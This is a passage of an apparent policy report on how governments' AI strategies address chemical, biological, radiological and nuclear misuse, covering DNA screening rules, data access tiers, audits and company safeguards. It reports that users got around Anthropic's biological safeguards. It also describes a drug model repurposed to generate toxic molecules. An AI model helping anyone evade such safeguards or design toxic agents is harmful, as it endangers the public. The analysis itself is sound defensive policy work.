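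There is a practical case for limiting oversight to laboratory work. A committee can inspect a laboratory, its materials and its containment, but a student can run a small model on a rented computer without anyone noticing. Some of the virologists in Walsh and Gronvall's study also wondered how regulation could apply to a person working on a computer.

The policy's only provision for computational work is a promise that the White House science office will convene officials to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* calls this a new oversight body, but the policy sets no deadline for it and gives it no power to stop a project and no duty to publish its findings. The policy also omits the 2024 recommendation that universities voluntarily oversee dual-use models, so on paper the United States now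 asks less of scientists who build these tools than it did two years ago.

The laboratory rules have more force. Lead scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Violators face the same funding penalties as under the DNA screening policy. Scientists at institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures.

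The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, while universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. In late July, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, announced that it was working on implementing the policy (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The policy is at level 3 and would reach level 4 for new grants once agencies wrote it into the grant terms.

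### Graded access to biological data

If data limits what these tools can do, governments could control the most dangerous data without restricting the software. Trump's AI Action Plan would mostly expand and improve the data instead. According to Hopkins, it calls for minimum quality standards for biological data used in AI training and suggests exploring a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal land. These steps would help developers, but neither is a safeguard against misuse.

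The plan also calls for secure computing environments at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, where approved users could work with restricted federal data. Officials could use the same facilities for risky pathogen data, though they would first have to decide which data to restrict.

Hopkins recommends that the sequencing programme leave out potential pandemic pathogens or keep their data secure. She describes a proposal for "Data Access Levels", under which most data would stay open, more sensitive data would require proof of identity, and the most sensitive would be available only to accredited users. She also wants CAISI to identify the datasets that could enable a pandemic, and the government to make federal funding conditional on scientists managing access to them.

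One precedent is GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences that checks its users' identities. Registration has not stopped scientists from using it for AI, since 38 of the models in Epoch AI's survey were trained on its data. Identity checks might deter a casual attacker but would not stop a qualified scientist with bad intentions.

*Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (Aveggio, Carter and colleagues, 2026) pairs the tiers with technical controls, such as secure computing enclaves and networks that let scientists analyse data held in several places. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND also recommends protecting biological tools and datasets.

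Nobody yet knows how much protection restricting some viral data would give. All life shares common ancestry, so a model may learn something about human viruses from distant organisms. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* explains that restrictions could reduce risk if dangerous abilities depend on the restricted data, but would achieve little if a model can recover those abilities from other sources. The UK AI Security Institute's October experiments with protein models are encouraging, because leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at viral tasks.

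Those models could regain the ability with further training, but an attacker would need the missing data, which access controls might keep out of reach. Existing public sequences have already been copied widely, so graded access makes most sense for data that scientists have yet to produce, especially measurements of what makes a virus transmissible or able to evade immunity. Hopkins warns that automated laboratories may soon generate such data in bulk.

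### Provisions outside the United States

It is unclear whether any other government has a provision specifically for biological design tools or pathogen data. China's guidance on keeping weapons data out of training comes close, but it addresses AI developers in general.

NTI interprets the EU's disclosure rules for generative AI as covering biological design tools. However, the large Evo 2 model used less than a quarter of the computation that normally triggers the EU's heavier duties. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a think tank proposal by Smith, Rose and colleagues, urged the British government to act on these tools.

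### Whether such rules would hinder medicine

Scientists worry that rules on computational work would slow research on vaccines and drugs without making anyone much safer. A model that predicts how a virus will escape immunity could help an attacker, but vaccine makers want the same predictions so they can update their vaccines in time.

Walsh and Gronvall interviewed 21 people between May and July 2024 and analysed 20 of the interviews, nearly all with academic virologists. Almost none wanted a list of prohibited computational experiments. Some argued that a design becomes dangerous only in a laboratory, where safety rules already apply. Others doubted that AI could make pathogens worse, because nature already does this so well and scientists cannot do it routinely. Most said that only laboratory results would convince them that a model could design a novel pathogen.

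*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) supports their doubts. The review found that studies of the danger were often speculative and that the biological tools available at the time posed no immediate risk.

Both sources predate the working bacteriophages designed with Evo models, which weaken the claim that AI cannot design a functioning virus. Walsh and Gronvall also interviewed only a small group. Most of the 84 people they contacted never replied, and few of those who took part knew the policy debate well. Still, they have a point about vague rules, since a committee cannot consistently apply a rule about "novel pathogens" if virologists disagree about what the term means.

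The argument that laboratory rules are enough is less convincing, because those rules work for scientists who apply for grants and answer to a committee. Someone planning an attack would do neither, and could download a finished tool that its developers had released legally. DNA screening might then be the only check before the laboratory work began.

Laboratory rules can also hinder medical work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts worry the July policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, but a cautious university might abandon a useful project to avoid a penalty.

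Aveggio and colleagues reply that security measures can help research if scientists design them in from the start. They propose, among other measures, attaching a standard record of the tool, its version and the user's request to each AI-generated design. Other scientists could use the record to reproduce the result, and a DNA supplier could use it to judge a suspicious order. Only the riskiest tools would need the fullest records.

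They concede that a standard would cost money to develop and add some paperwork. A public test of which tools are best at risky tasks could also help an attacker choose one, so they would share the sensitive results only with vetted people.

A narrow rule looks easier to defend than a broad one. Requiring a risk assessment for all 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey would waste a lot of time, but testing a dozen or so of the most worrying tools before release would not noticeably slow drug research. University groups seldom have biosecurity staff to do the testing, so Aveggio and colleagues want research funders to require security measures as a condition of grants and to pay for them.

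## Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks

Many of the CBRN tasks in government AI documents concern only biology, but the share varies. Every CBRN task in President Biden's 2023 executive order covered biology, and most covered nothing else. His national security memorandum a year later mentioned chemical weapons as often as biological ones.

### Counting the tasks

The table counts a task under each category that its text names, so a task about "CBRN threats" counts in all four columns.

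| Document | CBRN tasks | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear | Radiological | Biological only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 11 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| NSM-25, section on AI safety (2024) | 13 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 24 | 21 | 14 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

In Executive Order 14110, the White House set seven tasks specific to biology: the four on synthetic DNA, the National Academies study, NIST's benchmarks and the reports from developers. The emphasis on biology is clearest in the reporting duty, which covered models that could help with any CBRN weapon. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the only weapons-related test results that the order specifically required companies to report were those on biological weapons.

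The tasks in the 2024 White House memorandum follow the division of work between agencies. Ten pair chemical with biological risks, although the one on screening tools is mainly biological. The other three pair nuclear with radiological risks, and all belong to the Department of Energy. These counts don't measure the work involved. Building a permanent facility for testing models against secret weapons data, one of the department's three tasks, probably took more work than several of the other ten.

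President Trump has since revoked both documents. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a separate section on biosecurity but covers chemical, radiological and nuclear risks in its section on frontier models.

The count covers only the two American documents. Elsewhere, the known provisions are too few or too general for a useful comparison. Britain's 2023 white paper has one task, on biosecurity. China's guidance on training data mentions nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together but not radiological ones. The EU's Code of Practice treats CBRN as one risk, so a company has to consider all four categories but could put most of its effort into biology.

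### Chemical weapons

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) compares what AI could add to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. The year-long study, funded by the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, combined interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions. The specialists consulted broadly agreed that AI helps people who already have skills and equipment more than it helps beginners. The results are informed opinion rather than measurements of what models can do, and chemistry had the fewest respondents, with 17 to 34 per question compared with 29 to 53 for biology.

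For chemical weapons, the specialists agreed that AI can predict how toxic a molecule will be and help design new ones. It can also suggest alternative ways to make a known substance, which might help a buyer avoid export-controlled ingredients. An attacker would still have to obtain large quantities of ingredients, handle them without being poisoned or caught, and turn the product into a usable weapon. Most attackers have little reason to invent a new agent because the older ones already work.

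An experiment reported in 2022 shows how easy the design step can be. Scientists at the American firm Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a model built to steer drug designs away from toxicity and changed it to favor toxicity. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known nerve agents. The scientists did not make any of them, and many might have been impossible to make or less toxic than predicted.

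A chemical design model needs far less computation than a chatbot. Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for biological models but not for chemical ones, so the developer of a chemical design model would probably have had nothing to report.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, criticise this approach more generally. They argue that US policy cites CBRN weapons as its motive but uses computation to decide which systems it covers, which leaves out small, specialised ones. Most of their examples are military, but the argument also applies to chemistry. They propose judging a system partly by what it can do, whatever its developer intended. A regulator would have to apply that test carefully, because drug companies use toxicity models every day to keep medicines safe.

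The main existing control is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so a new nerve agent designed with AI would be illegal. But the convention's inspections and the export controls that Australia Group members coordinate both rely heavily on lists of known chemicals. A new molecule would not be on those lists, and customs officers might have no reason to stop it. Inspectors also work mainly at declared industrial sites, so they would not normally visit a rented workshop where someone made a small amount.

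The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024 and later set up a temporary working group of scientists to study it. This work can help member states decide whether to change the lists or the inspections, but it places no duty on AI developers.

For chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, AI strategies have mostly added model testing. Biden's 2024 memorandum also included a short-lived task on screening chemical research. His 2023 order tried to get DNA suppliers to check their customers, but neither document tried to do the same for suppliers of chemical ingredients.

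Outsiders are now less likely to learn what the chemical tests find. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. The same sources said the White House had also told CAISI to withdraw its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

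The specialists in Bajema and Zarka's study considered disinformation one of the most immediate risks for every type of weapon, and suggested that a convincing false report of a chemical attack might do more harm than a real one. Biden's order dealt with fake images and audio, but in a separate part that did not mention CBRN. Rules about what chatbots may say about chemistry would do little to help a hospital that received hundreds of frightened people after a false report of a gas attack.

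### Radiological weapons

Radiological weapons get the least attention in both American documents. The White House named them in only six of the 24 tasks, always together with nuclear weapons. Bajema and Zarka's study has no separate part on them either.

Amazon's trial found material uplift only in the radiological plans. One trial of written plans proves little about working devices, but it is a reason to test radiological risks separately, because a combined CBRN score could have hidden that uplift.

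The main physical barrier is getting hold of a strong radioactive source. Hospitals use such sources to treat cancer and industrial firms use them to inspect welds, so they are much more common than nuclear weapons material. National regulators license the people who hold them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a voluntary code of conduct on their security. A source strong enough to cause serious harm is also dangerous to anyone who steals it.

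Licensing works only if sellers check the licences. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that its investigators had used fake companies and forged licences to buy radioactive material from two American suppliers. The investigators refused delivery, so nobody was at risk.

No task in Biden's two documents dealt with that weakness. If a model helped someone write a better plan, the seller's licence check might still stop them. A regulator could require sellers to confirm every licence with the authority that issued it, which would work equally well against a buyer who had never used AI.

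### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest of the four to acquire, mainly because they need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Bajema and Zarka point out that AI cannot produce either. The plants that can are large, expensive and hard to hide, so even an excellent chatbot would not bring a lone person closer to having the material.

A government starting a weapons programme could gain more. AI could help its engineers sort through published research, fix problems in production and find suppliers. Bajema and Zarka expect established nuclear powers to benefit less because they have already refined their designs. They also warn that 3D printing combined with AI might shrink the factories needed for some components, leaving fewer signs for inspectors to detect.

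Existing controls cover nuclear material, equipment and weapons information. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, to confirm that they have not diverted material from peaceful uses. Supplier countries control exports of nuclear equipment. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about weapons design.

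Because of that law, most staff at AI companies cannot see the secret information, so they cannot tell whether a model has worked out something close to it. They need the government's help to grade a model's answers about warheads, whereas for answers about viruses they can hire biologists. The 2024 memorandum therefore told the Department of Energy to advise the president each year on whether the test results called for action, including action to prevent the disclosure of restricted data.

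The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* includes red-teaming in this testing, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) was to lead. The department does not appear to have published any scores. Withholding the questions and answers is understandable, but without scores, outsiders cannot judge whether the department met the memorandum's deadlines.

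The best-documented result is a safeguard that Anthropic and the NNSA built together. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, six months before the memorandum. It then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or history. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations. Sharing only the list meant that Anthropic did not need to see the secrets behind it or have the government read users' conversations.

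In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96% accurate in preliminary tests. It caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged no harmless ones. Anthropic had already begun using it on some of Claude's traffic, and offered the method to other developers through an industry group.

These are good results from a small test. Anthropic generated the few hundred prompts artificially, and real users write in less predictable ways. Even if testers try 100 harmless prompts without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would wrongly flag 30,000 of them. Anthropic found that news about the Middle East set off false alarms in real use, and it reduced them by having another system consider the wider context.

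The classifier is an operational safeguard, but no rule requires it. The collaboration began before the memorandum, but the memorandum might have extended it to other companies, since it ordered the NNSA to build a lasting capability to test frontier models.

It is unclear how much of this testing continues now that the memorandum is no longer in effect. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that NNSA head Brandon Williams spoke of keeping pace with industry and protecting the agency's assets. The agency had just approved its first cloud system for secret and restricted data. Testers could use such a system to check commercial models, but the NNSA announced it as support for the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI in science.

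### AI in nuclear command

The risk that AI helps someone acquire a nuclear weapon is different from the risk of using AI in the systems that control existing ones. The second risk is that governments that already have nuclear weapons might launch them by mistake or under pressure. A classifier that blocks questions about warhead design would not reduce this second risk.

Several nuclear-armed countries are already testing or using AI for early warning and targeting, according to Bajema and Zarka. The Strategist warns that AI-assisted cyberattacks could threaten nuclear facilities, and that AI could complicate decisions in a crisis. For example, an early-warning system might misidentify a satellite launch as an attack, leaving a president only minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

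Governments have mostly responded by promising that people will stay in charge. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar statements, according to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). NDM Bench, which Scale AI and the think tank CSIS published on 3 December, tests how AI models answer questions about nuclear policy.

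These promises are worthwhile but narrow. A human can make the final decision and still rely on an AI system's faulty account of what is happening. Countries also can't easily check what software others use in their command centres. Bajema and Zarka recommend international norms on meaningful human control, with ways to verify compliance.

A statement about nuclear command should not count as a CBRN misuse provision, because a country could promise never to let AI launch a missile and still have no policy on chatbots that help people make weapons. Hersman and colleagues include misuse and nuclear stability in one research agenda, which makes sense for researchers studying how AI affects deterrence. But governments need different staff for the two jobs, since testing a chatbot for weapons knowledge requires access to the model and weapons specialists, while an agreement on nuclear command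 requires diplomats and military officers.

### Why biology gets the most tasks

One explanation for the imbalance is that biology has the weakest controls on materials. A nuclear programme needs material that inspectors track, whereas a biologist can order DNA from a company and use ordinary laboratory equipment. Unlike chemical and radiological weapons, some biological agents can also spread from person to person, so a small release could become a pandemic.

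This explains much of the gap between biology and chemistry in Biden's 2023 order. Biology appears in seven more tasks, and four of those seven are the tasks on synthetic DNA, where the government was trying to create a new control. The same reason explains why nuclear weapons, by far the most destructive, get so few tasks.

The other explanation is that governments and researchers have neglected chemical risk. Bajema and Zarka warn that attention to biology may draw resources away from equally serious nuclear and chemical risks. They also think the literature on AI and biology concentrates on attackers' capabilities and pays too little attention to their intentions. Most attackers stick with methods they know, and terrorists have already killed people with chemical weapons, so by that reasoning these weapons deserve more attention.

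Neglect of chemical risks plausibly explains why American officials asked companies for biological test results but not chemical ones in the 2023 order, and set no compute threshold for chemical models. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' safeguards were much weaker outside biology, which also suggests that developers have put less work into the other categories. However, the 2024 memorandum gave chemistry almost the same tasks as biology, so American officials had noticed the problem by then. Trump later rescinded the memorandum, which removed most of the chemical tasks.

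Weak controls on biological materials are a good reason to give suppliers and laboratories more tasks in biology, but not to test models less thoroughly for chemical weapons. A company that already pays specialists to attack its biological safeguards could have chemists test its chemical safeguards in the same way. Governments could also ask custom chemical manufacturers to check unusual orders and the customers placing them, even when the molecules are not on any control list. This would be harder than screening DNA, because a list of dangerous molecules could never be complete and a chemist can often make the same product from different ingredients.

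## Whether strategy commitments become working safeguards

Three organisations have checked how far US agencies carried out the AI tasks that presidents gave them. They found that agencies are fairly good at issuing documents, but there is much less evidence of what happened afterwards. It is unclear whether anyone has similarly checked the CBRN provisions in another country's AI strategy.

### What the audits found

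The most recent check is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. It looked for public evidence on each of the plan's 103 recommendations up to 27 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan came out. It found that the administration had completed a public output for 7, partly implemented 54 and had work in progress on 9. The other 33 were not publicly verifiable.

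Agencies had at least partly carried out 59% of the plan, which is respectable for a document with so few deadlines. But "partly" can cover a wide range of progress, and most of the evidence consisted of guidance, requests for information, task forces and programme announcements.

The Wilson Center found little public evidence of progress on biosecurity. The administration had not issued a new DNA screening framework with the enforcement the plan called for, or set up a way for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Officials may have done some of this work in secret. Over the same period, the National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of cloud laboratories that scientists can program remotely. The plan had also asked for automated laboratories.

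Model testing had progressed further. CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, jointly with UK AISI, an assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. All three are Chinese models, so these publications reveal little about what CAISI finds in unreleased American ones. The Wilson Center also found no public record of how agencies use the results.

The White House issued its national policy on DNA screening ten weeks after the audit's cut-off date. The policy provides for supplier certification and penalties, the kind of enforcement the plan called for, so the finding on enforcement is out of date. The audit's finding on customer data still stands, and the policy does not close the gap for private buyers or settle NIST's funding. NTI points out that the policy calls for a review at least every four years, so it may also change.

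*Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*, from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), divides Biden's 2023 order into 150 requirements and counts one as implemented only if there is public evidence of it outside White House fact sheets. The White House claimed to have completed all 69 requirements due within 180 days. The researchers could confirm 49 (71%), judged 11 to be in progress and found no conclusive evidence for the other nine. At 90 days they had confirmed only 11 of 21, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*.

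Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker includes all 11 of the order's CBRN tasks. The table groups them by their last rating, from June 2024.

| Last rating | CBRN tasks in Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Implemented | Homeland Security's study; the DNA screening framework; NIST's work with the DNA industry |
| In progress | The National Academies study; NIST's benchmarks; developers' reports to Commerce |
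| Not rated | The funding condition on DNA purchases; stress tests of screening; the Department of Energy's testing tools; guidelines for security reviews of federal data; the reviews themselves |

The five unrated tasks all had deadlines after June 2024, when the researchers last updated the ratings. Agencies may have had until 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order, to finish the data reviews.

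A commitment can be rated "implemented" even when very little has been achieved. Biden ordered NIST to "initiate an effort" with the DNA industry, and in February 2024 NIST announced a two-year research agreement with a nonprofit, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Stanford reasonably rated this as implemented, because the order asked only for a start. When Trump revoked the order eleven months after the announcement, NIST still had not produced the technical standards that the effort was meant to lead to.

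The official audit of the order was more favourable but narrower. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined. GAO had chosen requirements that were due by the end of March, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. They included hiring AI staff and setting up a White House AI council, and none concerned CBRN weapons.

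GAO read agencies' internal documents and interviewed officials, whereas Stanford relied on public evidence. Agencies had therefore probably completed some of the tasks that Stanford could not confirm. They may also have carried out some of the 33 Action Plan recommendations that the Wilson Center could not verify.

Biden's order contained many small tasks with deadlines, while the Action Plan's recommendations are often broad and open-ended. Starting talks with an industry is much easier than making every federally funded institution change where it buys DNA. Comparing Stanford's figures with the Wilson Center's therefore doesn't show that Biden's agencies worked harder than Trump's.

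Outside the United States, reviews of biological policy are easier to find than reviews of AI strategies. Britain has an implementation report on its Biological Security Strategy for June 2023 to June 2025, linked in a gene synthesis briefing by ARI (2026). Britain's life sciences plan goes further by naming a senior official responsible for each action and promising yearly updates on implementation, according to Jones Day (2026). The 2023 AI white paper named no such official for its task on AI biosecurity risks, so outsiders do not know whom to ask about it.

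### Eleven provisions scored

The table scores eleven CBRN provisions on the 0 to 5 scale. It leaves out laws that no national strategy promised, such as California's. The number of months is counted from the strategy's publication to the date a legal duty or funding condition took effect.

| Provision | Published | Highest level | Position in December 2026 | Months to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
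| US order: study CBRN misuse of AI | October 2023 | 3 | Complete | None intended |
| US order: developers report to Commerce | October 2023 | 4 | Revoked | 3 |
| US order: funding condition on DNA purchases | October 2023 | 3 | Replaced | 18 on paper |
| US memorandum: guidance on computational research | October 2024 | 2 | Rescinded | Never |
| US Action Plan: CAISI tests frontier models | July 2025 | 3 | 3 | None; voluntary |
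| US Action Plan: rule on DNA purchases | July 2025 | 3 | 3 | 27 if on schedule |
| US Action Plan: suppliers share customer data | July 2025 | 2 | 2 | None so far |
| UK white paper: monitor AI biosecurity risks | March 2023 | 2 | 2 | None intended |
| EU white paper: legislate on AI | February 2020 | 4 | 4 | About 65 |
| China, TC260 framework: keep weapons data out of training | September 2024 | 2 | 2 | None; guidance |
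| Australia, National AI Plan: group on synthetic biology and AI | December 2025 | 1 | 1 | None intended |

**US order, study.** Homeland Security delivered its report after six months, and level 3 is the most a study can reach.

Commerce began requiring reports from developers within three months of the US order, so this provision gets a 4. Stanford rated it "in progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply. Anyone who wants evidence that a specific company had to report could give it a 3. The reporting requirement lasted about a year.

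The US order's funding condition on DNA purchases was due to start in April 2025, after Trump had revoked the order, and no agency is known to have enforced it. The Wilson Center, however, describes the 2024 framework as still applying to federal life sciences funding in August 2026. If that is correct, the score would be 4 rather than 3.

Funding agencies were to have the requirement in place within 180 days of the release of OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) in April 2024, which meant October. The delay in starting mattered because the requirement would otherwise have been in force for almost three months before Trump took office, and universities would already have been choosing suppliers to comply with it.

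**US memorandum.** The guidance apparently never came out, and an unpublished draft would not raise the score.

The US Action Plan scores 3 for model tests. CAISI has signed agreements with companies and has a record of evaluations, but the companies can withdraw. Because the scale measures duties, the score probably understates what CAISI does. A reader who cares more about whether tests happen than about whether the law requires them might score it higher.

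**US Action Plan, DNA purchases.** The White House has issued the policy, but it will not take full effect until October 2027, which is 27 months after the Action Plan. The delay is 47 months if counted from Biden's order, which is fairer if the two rules are versions of one idea. The White House issued the policy under a separate order on biological research, so a sceptic could give the Action Plan no credit for it and leave the plan's provision at 2.

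**US Action Plan, customer data.** The Wilson Center found no mechanism for sharing the data, and the November policy did not create one.

The UK government assigned the white paper's monitoring task and later consulted on its register of AI risks. UK AISI also measures biological and chemical capabilities, but the white paper gave the task to a different team. A reader who counts the institute's work as fulfilling the task would give the provision a 3.

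The EU white paper scores 4. The AI Act's duties on the most capable models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office is not known to have checked a company's CBRN tests, which rules out a higher score. These duties are only weakly linked to the white paper, since lawmakers added them later. If that link is not accepted, the European Union has no entry in the table.

China's TC260 framework includes an instruction to developers about weapons data, but no binding measure repeats it. The framework could also count as implementing China's Global AI Governance Initiative, in which case it would score a 3.

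Australia's plan describes Home Affairs as coordinating a group but does not mention weapons or give the group a task that anyone could check.

No provision reaches level 5, and only the European one is both in force and at level 4. As Gammack, the DNA company chief executive, points out, a government rule without audits or penalties is in effect a voluntary guideline.

Of the two provisions that reached level 4, Biden's took three months to get there and depended on one president. The European duty took more than five years, but a new Commission could not cancel it on its first day in office.

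### Who gets credit for companies' safeguards

Someone who asks a leading chatbot for help with a dangerous virus will probably encounter a safeguard that none of these provisions required. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included classifiers to block help with CBRN weapons and tighter security for the model's files. In July OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and added safeguards. Both companies acted as a precaution, without proof that their models had crossed the thresholds in their own policies.

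The timing suggests that governments did not force companies to adopt these safeguards. Trump had revoked the US reporting duty in January 2025, and the European duties did not start until August. Anthropic had published the policy behind ASL-3 in September 2023, a month before Biden's order. UK AISI also found that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort each company had put in. If government rules had been the main cause, companies subject to the same rules should have had more similar safeguards.

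Governments had already been applying pressure, though. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for dangers including biosecurity risks. In Seoul in May 2024, they promised to set risk thresholds and keep their models below them. OpenAI's "High" classification came about two weeks before the European duties began. The company had known that date for a year, so it may have been preparing for the law as well as following its own policy.

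A later document, the governance framework OpenAI published in May 2026, has clearer signs of European influence. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covers cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are the four risks that signatories of the EU Code must assess. Anthropic's proposals to governments the following month left out manipulation and added AI that automates research and development. Since companies do not all arrive at the same four risks independently, OpenAI probably took its list from the Code.

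Companies have also influenced governments. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to produce a document much like the one Anthropic already had. In 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to test their models, publish the findings and answer to a public agency.

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have adopted some biological safeguards in 2025 without any national strategy. Both companies already had written policies, their test results worried them, and a disaster would have ruined their business. Governments most likely influenced the timing and details. Anthropic's nuclear classifier is different because it depended on help from government weapons experts.

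This conclusion does not apply to companies that are less worried. A legal duty would change more at Meta, which has released models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, than at a company that already does most of what the law requires.

Companies can also weaken their own safeguards when a competitor gets ahead. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* finds company policies useful but inconsistent and vulnerable to competitive pressure. It recommends that the government set the safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them. Auditors might keep up with new models better than a regulator. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, the government would have to watch for lenient ones.

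DNA screening also raises the question of how much credit Biden's order deserves. Epstein and colleagues show that companies were screening long before the order, and even the updated guidance in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) came out 17 days before he signed the order.

Even so, some suppliers now cite the executive order when explaining their screening. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening* describes the industry consortium's guidelines as designed to comply with Executive Order 14110, although the consortium is much older than the order. Biosynthesis, another supplier, cites section 4.4(b) when it tells customers that it follows the 2024 framework. These statements show that the executive order gave suppliers a reason to make public declarations, but not that either company started checking customer orders it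 would otherwise have ignored. Biden's clearer contribution was to order the funding condition.

### What the provisions that advanced had in common

Whether a strategy names a lead agency is not a very good predictor of whether a commitment succeeds. The Action Plan names OSTP to lead the work on sharing customer data, which has made no visible progress. It names no lead agency for the DNA purchasing rule, which has advanced, probably because Trump had already assigned OSTP to rewrite the screening framework in another order. Naming an agency may matter less than whether the president's staff keep asking for the result.

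Agencies kept closest to deadlines while the president who had set them was still in office. Homeland Security and OSTP each finished their main task under Biden's order two days late. OSTP then missed Trump's 2025 deadline for the new screening framework by 15 months, and the deadline for guidance on computational research passed after the president who set it had left office. Agencies can also meet a deadline by issuing a document that changes little.

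Funding conditions have been more useful. A government that already pays for research can attach rules to the money without waiting for a legislature, and universities that break those rules could lose a lot of funding. Both administrations chose this method for DNA synthesis. In the July 2026 policy on dangerous biological research, which also relies on funding conditions, officials acknowledge that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such work everywhere, as Jones Day reports.

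Commitments have generally fared better where industry supported them. Many DNA suppliers want a mandate, and leading AI developers let CAISI test their models. But Stanford's tracker records resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress to the reporting duty, which did not last. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the progress of DNA screening to industry support, bipartisan security concerns and a series of biosecurity incidents.

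Support for mandatory screening may be less widespread than it looks. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that many companies favour it, but bases this on interviews with gene synthesis companies and with scientists who had already publicly supported legislation. Suppliers that do not currently screen have little reason to discuss the subject with a researcher.

Provisions that survived the change of president in January 2025 also got further, partly because a revoked duty cannot advance. Model testing and DNA screening may have survived because both could be presented as protecting the country from foreign enemies and terrorists, and because neither required the new administration to regulate AI companies, whereas the reporting duty did.

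These patterns are only suggestive. They come from eleven provisions, seven of them American, and two of those seven are versions of the same DNA rule. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, nearly three times the number of cases. Nobody has compared similar provisions that differed in only one respect, such as two DNA rules, one with a funding condition and one without. It is also easy to explain a provision's success after learning that it succeeded.

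### Whether the risk has fallen

None of this shows that an attack has become less likely. A ministry can issue a regulation that nobody follows, or one that requires companies to run the wrong test.

Attacks are too rare for counting them to show whether a safeguard works. Suppose the chance of an AI-enabled biological attack were 1% a year and a new safeguard halved it. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no attack would rise from about 90% to about 95%. A decade without an attack would be likely either way, so it would be almost no evidence that the safeguard worked.

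Governments would do better to measure something that happens more often. They could send suppliers disguised orders for dangerous DNA and count how many are filled, as NIST is meant to do. For chatbots, they could track how long an expert needs to get past the safeguards, which UK AISI already measures. Monrad and colleagues add a target officials could easily forget, which is that legitimate customers should still be able to buy genetic material cheaply and without much trouble. A supplier that refused every unusual order would stop all the dangerous ones, but it would also be useless to a vaccine laboratory.

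Safeguards burden legitimate users in AI too. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around its biological safeguards and its limits on use from certain regions. The company described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm. The safeguards may be too strict for ordinary research, and determined people with scientific training can get past them.

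How well a safeguard works may depend on the attacker. RAND expects that restricting access to materials and information could stop a lone person with few resources, but a well-funded group or a state may be able to get around these barriers. Higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught may do more to deter them. A government could therefore reach level 5 on every provision in the table and still have done little about a foreign weapons programme.

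Safeguards also depend on one another. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND study, describes today's safeguards as "fragmented across companies, governments and countries". An AI company might ban a user for asking how to modify a virus, and the same person could order DNA the next day from a supplier that didn't know about the ban. Both companies would have followed their rules. A government would have to test the whole system to find out whether it works, with officials playing an attacker who moves from the chatbot to the DNA supplier and then to the laboratory.
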